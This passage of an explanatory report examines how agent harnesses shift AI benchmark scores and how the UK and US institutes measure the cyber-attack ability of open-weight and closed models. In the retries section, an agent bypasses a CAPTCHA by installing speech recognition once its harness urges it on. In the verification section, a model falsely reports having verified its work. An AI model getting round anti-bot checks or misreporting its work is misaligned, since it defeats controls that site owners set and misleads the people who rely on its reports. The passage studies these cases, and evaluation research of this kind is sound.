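| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| A's lead | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | −10 |

Harness 2 raises the two models' average from 65 to 75 in every column, so the harness effect is the same throughout. In the last column, both models average 70 across the two harnesses, so the model effects are zero. A's 10-point lead in one harness and B's 10-point lead in the other come entirely from the interaction.

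The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs models in more than one harness, and Zhang and colleagues cite its results on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% in SWE-agent to 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so there was no interaction between model and harness for this pair, and Claude led by 22 points in each harness. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, about 14 more than either of the others.

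### Harness-Bench: ten models in seven harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks from business operations, research, software and systems engineering. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Hermes, Goose and Nanobot. Three of the models are closed versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and the other seven come from open-weight families. Each model-harness pair attempted every task once, with a limit of 150 turns.

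The grader divides each task into three to seven parts with fixed weights and adds up the weights of the parts that pass. On one task, an agent that cleans a set of sales data correctly but gets the report wrong scores 0.79. A forbidden action, such as disclosing sensitive data, reduces the score to zero. The table gives each model's average score out of 100, followed by the difference between its best and worst harness on three measures.

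| Model | Average score | Spread in score | Spread in share of tasks scoring at least 0.80 | Spread in share with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
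| Kimi K3 | 66.0 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.8 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.2 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 52.8 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.1 |

The overall average is 65.0. Model effects range from +5.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to −12.2 for Qwen, and harness effects from +2.4 for OpenCode to −4.8 for Nanobot. The largest interaction is −24.4 points, for Qwen in Goose.

Among the stronger models, Kimi K3 in Claude Code shows the clearest interaction between model and harness. Kimi's average is 1.1 points above the overall average of 65.0, and Claude Code's is 0.9 above it, so without an interaction the pair should score about 67.0. It scored 60.0, about 7 points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore leads Kimi by 11.6 points in Claude Code but by 1.5 in OpenCode. On a separate set of 26 tasks involving images and other media, Kimi leads Sol by 12 points in OpenClaw and trails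 it by 41 in Codex, though so few tasks give only a rough estimate.

Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the errors in a sample of runs. Two people independently checked 100 of them and agreed with the model on 97% and 98%. In Claude Code, Kimi stalled in 7 of 80 sampled runs, repeating decisions or investigations without acting on them, which was the highest rate of any model-harness pair on the 274 tasks. The labels show what went wrong but not which feature of Claude Code caused it.

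Smaller differences in this experiment may be due to chance, because each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once. The paper gives confidence intervals for two comparisons of average scores, both about ±3.5 points.

### What choosing a harness for each model gains

If some harnesses suit particular models better, a user should gain by choosing a harness for each model. Yao and colleagues tested this by choosing harnesses on one group of tasks and measuring the results on another. Compared with using the best single harness for all models, choosing one for each model raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by less than 0.2 points.

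That gain is much smaller than the spreads in the table, which compare the best harness with the worst. Few users would stay with the worst harness, and the one that does best on one group of tasks may have scored highest by chance or because it suits those tasks in particular. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has almost the same average score in Codex and OpenCode, but it earned full credit on 25 tasks in Codex alone and on 31 others in OpenCode alone.

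### Why the success threshold changes the result

Yao and colleagues tested whether stronger models depend less on their harness, as developers often assume. They calculated how much each model's results vary across the seven harnesses and correlated that variation with the model's average score. If success means scoring at least 0.80, the correlation is −0.73, so stronger models vary less. If success means full credit, the correlation is +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten models.

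The two thresholds measure different things. An agent usually reaches the threshold of 0.80 if it completes the main work, and the stronger models do that about equally often in every harness. A weaker model in an unsuitable harness may produce nothing useful, as Qwen often did in Goose.

Even strong models miss some of the details required for full credit. In one task, the agent must review expense claims against a company policy and cite every clause that applies. Of the 70 combinations, 64 got the main rulings right, but 21 of those left out an exception they should have cited. GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least 0.80 in 57% of its attempts and earned full credit in 27%. About 30% of its attempts were therefore near misses, compared with 16% for Gemma, a much weaker model. Strong models have more near misses, and a harness can change the result of one by prompting one more check or losing one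 requirement from the context.

Chance also makes the relation harder to see in full-credit rates. Comparisons of these rates have a margin of error of four to five points either way, so seven equally good harnesses could easily differ by that much from best to worst. The spreads for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma are no larger than this, but the 13.5-point spread for the two GLM models is too large to dismiss as chance.

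The threshold also affects the comparison between open-weight and closed models. Sol has the highest average score, but GLM-5.3 in OpenCode has the highest full-credit rate of any combination, at 35.8%. Sol's best rate is 32.1%, in Hermes. In Codex, Sol leads GLM-5.3 by 24.8% to 22.3%.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.1 in four harnesses

In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 67 office tasks that mix languages, such as reading Korean instructions alongside Chinese log files and English procedures, and ran eight models on them in four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and was also the most sensitive to the harness, which is a counterexample to the idea that strong models are less sensitive. Its score ranged from 0.923 in Claude Code to 0.698 in Codex, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 varied by only 0.009. The table also includes GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed in July.

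| Harness | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.1 | Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.923 | 0.785 | 0.855 | +0.138 | +0.068 |
| Hermes | 0.805 | 0.790 | 0.823 | +0.015 | −0.018 |
| OpenClaw | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.853 | −0.005 | −0.075 |
| Codex | 0.698 | 0.781 | 0.887 | −0.083 | −0.189 |

Opus scored 14 points higher than GLM-5.1 in Claude Code but 8 points lower in Codex. Almost all of that change comes from Opus's score. Claude Opus 4.7 also had its lowest score in Codex, so Codex seems to suit Claude models badly in general.

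The scores are somewhat high because each is the average from the best of three complete runs. The benchmark also reports an average that uses each task's best result from the three runs. On that measure, Opus reaches 0.786 in Codex and GLM-5.1 reaches 0.801, a difference of 1.5 points. Opus could therefore do much of the work in Codex, but not consistently. The paper's text also contradicts its table on several other entries, including GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, so the GLM-5.2 column should be read with more caution than the other two.

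Changing the harness can shift the difference between GLM-5.2's and Opus 4.8's scores by 26 points. CAISI, which used only one harness, put GLM-5.2 behind Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench. These results don't show that CAISI was wrong, because PortBench tests quite different work.

### How much of the variation comes from the harness

Zhang and colleagues claim that the harness often matters more than the model, but only for long tasks and leading models of similar ability. In their own test, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses they built for the purpose. The simplest had no retries or checks. The most elaborate retried failed tool calls, checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points.

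The design made a large harness effect likely, because the researchers chose models with nearly equal scores and deliberately made the harnesses unequal. Wang and colleagues found the opposite order in *MedicalHarness*, where they ran five open-weight models of very different ability in five released harnesses. They ran each combination three times on each of 107 tasks, for 8,025 runs.

A third experiment, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), paired five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks, including 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. The harnesses were OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen.

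The next table shows the share of variation that each effect explains. The *MedicalHarness* figures are the paper's averages over four kinds of task, and the rest are calculated from the published scores. Only *MedicalHarness* separates chance variation from the interaction, so the interaction figures in the other rows include chance variation.

| Experiment | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction | Chance |
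|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harness-Bench*, all models | 10 × 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% | – |
| *Harness-Bench*, without Gemma and Qwen | 8 × 7 | 31% | 28% | 41% | – |
| *PolyWorkBench* | 8 × 4 | 44% | 18% | 38% | – |
| *MedicalHarness* | 5 × 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues' test | 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% | – |
| *Finding the Right Fit*, Terminal-Bench | 5 × 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% | – |

The model's share runs from 3% to 88% depending on which models and harnesses the researchers include, so there is no general answer to whether the model or the harness matters more. Removing the two weakest models from *Harness-Bench* lowers the model's share from 51% to 31%. The remaining eight models are close in ability, and for them the model and the harness matter about equally. Comparing these eight is a fairer test of Zhang and colleagues' claim than their own experiment, and it partly supports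 the claim.

The harness's effect also depends on the kind of task. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness and its interaction with the model together account for 40% of the variation when agents search long patient histories, but only about 15% when they choose and run clinical calculators. On data workflows, where agents rarely succeed, chance accounts for 40%.

Even when the interaction between model and harness explains little of the overall variation, the gap between two models can change a lot from one harness to another. On Terminal-Bench, the model explains 88% of the variation because the models range from very weak to very strong. Yet of the 63 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31, while in PI Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Only one run per task was counted, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation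 for the 24-task change in the gap between the two harnesses.

### Tool formats

Tool names and inputs differ between harnesses, and a model may use the wrong ones. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen called tools that didn't exist 69 times in Goose and never in OpenCode. Of those calls, 68 were for a tool that reads text files. OpenCode has one, but in Goose, models are meant to read files through the command line, which the other models did. Kimi K3 had similar trouble in OpenHands, where it repeatedly called the editing tool without supplying the new text. It didn't have this problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

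A model may score higher in one harness than in another because its training made it familiar with that harness. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a study in which further training raised the same model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's own harness, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model probably had little left to learn about Qwen Code's tools. Anyone with enough computing power can train an open-weight model to use a particular harness, so a poor score in an unfamiliar harness may be easier to fix than a lack of general ability.

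As on SWE-bench, a model does not always score highest in its developer's own harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Opus 5 had its highest score in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but it solved five fewer Terminal-Bench tasks there than in OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never had its highest score in Codex.

Some harnesses hide tools behind a search function to save context, but this can cause problems. Wang and colleagues tested a version that required the model to search for a tool and then call it through a second, general-purpose tool. An older Qwen model usually found the right tool but then tried to call it directly, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations. The model's score was unchanged, but it used three times as many tokens.

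### Context trimming

Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once, so the harness has to shorten the history. Wang and colleagues measured how much summaries help by switching them off in a harness they built, with the text limit set low enough for summaries to matter. On web browser tasks, the older Qwen model's score fell from 0.44 to 0.05 because 67 of 72 runs exceeded the limit. At the models' normal limits, the released harnesses summarised in only 2–5% of runs, so differences in summarising can explain only a small part of those harnesses' scores.

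Trimming a model's history badly can do more harm than leaving it long. In 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash in Nanobot, the harness replaced the results of tool calls with a notice before the model had seen them. In one of these runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of the same program and did not begin its repair until its 46th request, while in Codex it finished the whole task in 12 requests.

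### Retries and stopping rules

Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on whether the harness reports it. Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two harnesses, openJiuwen and PI, while moving text in a picture. It started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit, so the program kept running. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, checked the picture and completed the task. PI sets no time limit on commands, so Kimi received no message and the task ran out of time.

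In *Finding the Right Fit*, 34 PI runs on two of the benchmarks ended with a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra largely avoided this problem by setting its own time limit on 56–67% of its commands. Its best Terminal-Bench score was in PI, at \$4.66 per task; in DeepSeek Harness it scored lower and cost \$19.94 per task. A sparse harness can therefore suit a model that already takes such precautions but lower the score of one that relies on the harness for them.

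OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This rule stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because of Kimi's faulty editing calls, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. openJiuwen, by contrast, prompts the model to continue from its partial reasoning when a reply reaches the length limit. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

In 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI, the provider's connection broke off during a reply, and the benchmark counted these runs as failures. These failures had little to do with Kimi's reasoning or PI's rules about commands, so the comparison partly measures how well each harness handles an unreliable service.

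A rule that raises the score doesn't always make the agent behave better. On one task, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and stopped to ask the user to complete it, as many companies would prefer. Two harnesses ended the run with a score of zero. openJiuwen instead sent its standard message to keep working, and the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and received full marks.

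### Verification

Some harnesses prompt the agent to check its work before it finishes, which helps if the agent has missed a step. In *MedicalHarness*, a reminder to submit the answer file raised a Qwen model's score on patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51. On clinical calculations and patient histories, the harnesses usually differed much more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were.

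A general request to check again helps less when a model has misunderstood what counts as correct. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, and it ended 35 of them by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared its design at one moment with its own model of the console at a different moment, found no difference and declared success. When openJiuwen prompted it for a final check, Kimi repeated the faulty comparison. In DeepSeek Harness, Kimi fixed the remaining fault and passed.

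### Harnesses that do the model's work

At the other extreme, a harness can do so much that the choice of model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this for its own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to download pages of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned data. The original harness retried failed downloads, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

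The grader was also flawed, because it checked the format of the submission and the agent's description of it, but not the records themselves. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

To separate the two problems, the researchers tested seven models on one task with both harnesses and both graders. In the original harness, all seven models submitted identical files, so even an accurate grader gave them identical scores. When the models had to do the work themselves and the grader checked the records, four scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 scored zero.

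The zeros don't necessarily mean that a model made bad decisions. When the harness handled the paging and the output file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. When Llama had to write out the whole file itself, it submitted an empty one. A harness that leaves this clerical work to the model can exaggerate the difference between models, because the work has little to do with the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

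The same researchers tested three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 27 points, and GPT-4o went from a tie with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to last place. They used only 15 tasks for each combination of model and harness and think chance variation is about as large as the differences, so this is weak evidence about τ-bench itself.

Less extreme harnesses can also hide differences between models. A harness that catches every faulty call and restarts every stalled run removes the advantage of a model that rarely has these problems. A customer using that harness would see the smaller gap in practice, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the models can do by themselves.

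### One common harness, the best harness or the full grid

Evaluators who want a fair comparison can run every model in one common harness, run each model in its best harness, or test every model in every harness. This choice can affect the result more than the choice of models does. The table shows how far two closed models lead the open-weight GLM-5.3, in percentage points, calculated from the Terminal-Bench results in *Finding the Right Fit*.

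| Comparison | Claude Opus 5's lead over GLM-5.3 | GPT-6 Astra's lead over GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both in OpenHands | +15.9 | +7.9 |
| Both in DeepSeek Harness | −7.9 | +9.5 |
| Both in PI | −1.6 | +28.6 |
| Both in openJiuwen | 0.0 | +12.7 |
| Each in its best of the four | +14.3 | +17.5 |
| Average over all four | +1.6 | +14.7 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GLM-5.3 in every row, so it is fairly safe to conclude that it is the stronger model on these tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Whether Claude Opus 5 leads at all depends on the harness.

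Testing models in a common harness shows which one works best in that harness, which is what a company needs to know if it wants to replace the model in an existing agent product. CAISI and Artificial Analysis both compare models this way. It is the cheapest approach, and it keeps developers from scoring higher by putting more work into the harness. But scores from one harness can't show whether that harness suits some models better than others.

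Giving each model its best harness shows how much each can do with good support. This is useful to a buyer who can choose both the model and the harness, and to an official who wants to know the most dangerous thing a model could do. But the result depends on how hard the evaluators search for the best harness. If seven harnesses were equally good for a model and Harness-Bench's margins of error applied, the highest of the seven scores would be about 1.7 points too high through luck alone. A developer could gain that advantage over an equally good rival model by trying seven harnesses for its own model and only one for the rival. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting scores on another, as Yao and colleagues did.

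The full grid shows whether a lead survives a change of harness, and it is the only one of the three that measures the interaction between model and harness. It is also expensive, because the cost of a single pass is multiplied by the number of models, harnesses and repeated runs. One pass through the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks with GPT-6 Astra cost about \$290 in PI and \$1,260 in DeepSeek Harness. The average over the grid also depends on which harnesses are included, so it is not a neutral measure of ability. Adding another harness that suits Claude would increase its lead, even if nobody would use that harness with GLM.

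To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general, the best compromise is to run every model in a small set of harnesses. Two common harnesses plus each developer's own would be enough to reveal a reversal like the one in *PolyWorkBench*. For a buyer, the most useful test is of the model and harness they intend to use together.

### Mandatory disclosure and its critics

Evaluators need to tell readers what they ran, whichever policy they choose. Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a "Harness Card" describing the computing environment and limits, the agent's tools and permissions, how the harness shortens the history, its rules for retrying and stopping, what it records, and how it checks results. They also recommend testing at least two models in two harnesses and reporting how often the models' ranking changes.

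Those who want to make developers disclose their harness settings argue that nobody can attribute a higher score to the model if the harness changed as well. Their best-known example is Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro, but even there no one has published the settings behind the higher score. Disclosure also takes little work compared with running every model in every harness, since developers already know their settings.

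Leaving the harness out of a report is not yet justified, because it is uncertain whether better models will soon manage their own context and recover from their own errors well enough that the harness stops mattering. The lower sensitivity of strong models at Harness-Bench's 0.80 threshold supports this prediction, but the results for full credit do not, and neither does Claude Opus 4.8's 22-point range in *PolyWorkBench*. Zhang and colleagues also point to an automated search for better harnesses that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

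Others would prefer to standardise the harness. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models, but readers would still need a description of the standard harness to judge which models it suits. Companies also have little reason to adopt the same harness, because their own harnesses are part of what they sell.

Separating the model from the harness is artificial for a customer comparing Claude Code with Codex, because that customer is buying a complete agent. But someone who wants to know whether an open-weight model could replace Claude inside Claude Code needs to separate them. The distinction also matters for launch tables, which usually present their scores as properties of the model.

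Commercial secrecy is a more practical difficulty, because a developer may not want to publish the instructions and recovery rules that make its product work well. Products also change quickly. Claude Code, for example, updates itself and went through several versions during the *MedicalHarness* study. A card could give the version number, the limits and the list of tools without revealing the code, and those details would be enough to explain many of the discrepancies between published scores.

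Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure cannot stop a developer from choosing the harness that makes its model look best. Requiring developers to list every harness they tried, with the scores, would make selective reporting harder, but outsiders would still have to trust that the list was complete.

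## Cyber tests by the UK and US institutes: short tasks against long simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems, and it gives the same models both short exercises and long simulated operations. The gap between open-weight and closed models was wider on the long tests, but those tests are harder to interpret.

Governments pay particular attention to cyber skills because an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it is released. Anyone who has downloaded it can remove its safeguards and run it privately, where its developer can't watch for misuse or ban users as the developer of a closed model can. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without those controls.

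### Seventy short tasks and a 32-step network

Each short task tests a specific skill, such as cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks in its July 2026 comparison, 18 require a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

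The long test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It has about 20 computers in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps it completed per run.

| Open-weight model | 70 short tasks | The Last Ones |
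|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the two closed models at all four levels of difficulty. Its longer lag on the simulated network attack therefore seems to come more from the attack's length than from the difficulty of the individual skills, although eight expert tasks are a small sample.

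DeepSeek V4 Pro fell further behind. Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the cyber frontier when Anthropic released it, so the best closed models must have passed DeepSeek's level more than seven months before DeepSeek reached it. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag leaves out this result. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, and DeepSeek's result on the network would fit that older range. The evidence that the gap has narrowed comes mainly from the short tasks and from GLM-5.2.

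### What a stalled run leaves open

AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence than its short tasks, partly because it has so few ranges. Ten runs on one network even out the luck of individual runs, but if a single step happens to expose a weakness of GLM-5.2, it will lower the results of all ten. AISI reports broadly consistent results on its other ranges, which makes it less likely that a single step explains the result.

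The average number of steps completed also doesn't show why a model failed. The steps form a chain, so a model that can't get past step 11 never attempts the other 21. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It may not have known how to carry out the next step, or it may have known how but forgotten something it found earlier, repeated an approach that had already failed, or dropped a good plan.

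The reason a model fails at a long attack helps predict how it could improve. A model that lacks security knowledge needs more training in security. If it has the knowledge but loses track of a long job, a better harness might be enough, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can build one. Evaluators could distinguish the two cases with a test that AISI does not report running. They would turn the step where a model stalls into a short task and put everything it should have learned by then in the instructions. A model that then succeeds has the skill but can't sustain the work.

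Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that advances from step 11 to step 17 may have solved six hard problems, or one hard problem followed by five easy ones.

The security research company Irregular also tested GLM-5.2, using short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for flaws in real systems. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model performed best on the short tasks. This supports AISI's finding but doesn't explain it, since the longer tests may also require knowledge that the short ones don't.

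### Kimi K3 on the same network

AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before its weights were available. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they called the results preliminary. The table combines the institutes' figures with the more exact ExploitBench percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

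| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions in ten runs | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench faults fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the strongest US models, but ten runs are too few to measure the gap precisely. One completion in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, and seven completions with a rate from 35% to 93%.

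The apparent size of the lag also depends on the measure. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model's first version succeeded in three of ten runs and a later version in six. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three. With so few runs, one success in ten is statistically indistinguishable from three. Measured by first full completion, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind, even though its average run ended 11.5 steps earlier than those of the best US models in July.

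The Decoder suggests that Kimi's weakness in cyber tests may come from distillation, or training one model on another's output. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on output from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so training data from Fable would contain little such help. That would explain why Kimi does better on general benchmarks than on cyber ones, but so would a lack of training on cyber tasks. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and its scores rose sharply.

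### How ExploitBench gives partial credit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get in turning a known software fault into a working attack. It uses 41 faults in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives a faulty copy of V8 and the developers' fix, and has 300 turns to show how much control the fault can give it.

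The grader awards up to 16 flags for each fault: two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the fault, four for limited control over the program's memory, five for wider control, and two for taking over the program. Automatic checks with random challenges decide each flag, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming success.

CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model captures. If all 16 flags applied to every fault, a model that always triggered the fault but never gained any control would capture 5 of 16, or 31%. So Kimi K3's 32% doesn't mean it succeeded on a third of the tasks. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 ever captured the last flag, which requires running code of the attacker's choice. A pass-or-fail benchmark would have scored both models zero and not shown Kimi's lead.

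CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, in its own assessment, completed on July 8. The model scored 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The three-point difference, about half a flag per fault, is larger than chance would usually produce.

For the earlier score, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and allowed 300 messages per task. It also switched on AutoNudge, which is probably the mid-run coaching that Lee and Brumley test separately. The joint assessment doesn't disclose its harness, its budget or whether it used coaching, so the cause of the change is unknown. Coaching is one possible cause, since Lee and Brumley found that it helps some models and hurts others.

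The closed models' scores changed much more. In CAISI's earlier assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%. The strongest US models in the joint assessment average 76.2%, but UK AISI and CAISI don't name them. They may be newer models, or a different setup may have raised their scores. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the top grew from 36 points to 52 in two weeks, which can't be because GLM-5.2 got worse.

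ExploitBench soon stopped being useful for comparing the best models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original benchmark but 39.0% on a version with faults from the previous three months. The newer faults may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Lee and Brumley published the benchmark's code and the full records of the public models' runs, so later models could have trained on them. GPT-6 Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind, while Z.ai reported 12% for its own model, GLM-5.3. The two runs may have been set up differently, but the difference in scores is too large to dismiss.

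### Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The model's cyber scores again depend on how much each test demands. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. According to Lee and Brumley, CyberGym mainly checks whether a model can make a faulty program crash, while most of the flags on ExploitBench require more than a crash.

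In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the overall lag at four months, so on Epoch's scales open-weight models are further behind in cyber skills than they are overall.

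A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, instead compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without help. The two views are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do some of what Mythos Preview does but less often, since an index averages over many tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the risks of a rival that gives its weights away.

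Irregular's tests fit Epoch's estimate better. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Its average success rate therefore can't be higher than 23%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's multi-stage benchmark. If that benchmark consists of the same 13 scenarios, GLM-5.3 was behind both.

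A model that lags by six months can still do serious damage. In another test from October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that users had not yet received to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly \$1,000 each.

### The closed frontier on Zero Energy

By December 2026 the best closed models had gone far beyond The Last Ones, which has a deliberate path for the attacker to find, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), this simulated company network has no planted route, so a model has to find its own. The table gives the results reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

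| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |

OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to succeeding almost every time in one generation. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The two newest models can no longer be separated by their success rates on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra is much faster and cheaper.

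The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence of progress over GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show how often the public version would succeed against a company with active defenders.

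Open-weight models have also advanced. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's latest model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than the older ones. Mythos 5 dates from June, four months before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and five months before it released the weights. AISI concluded that the gap it measured in July had "broadly held".

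Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, which is how AISI had described Zero Energy a week earlier. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed Zero Energy in every run that finished. When the best models improve this quickly, a model that is a few months behind can fail every attempt at a test that the newest model almost always completes.

### Elicitation and token budgets

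Evaluators can underestimate a model if they put little effort into elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that suit the model. AISI says its July results probably understate the open-weight models' best performance slightly, because it didn't tune its setup for them.

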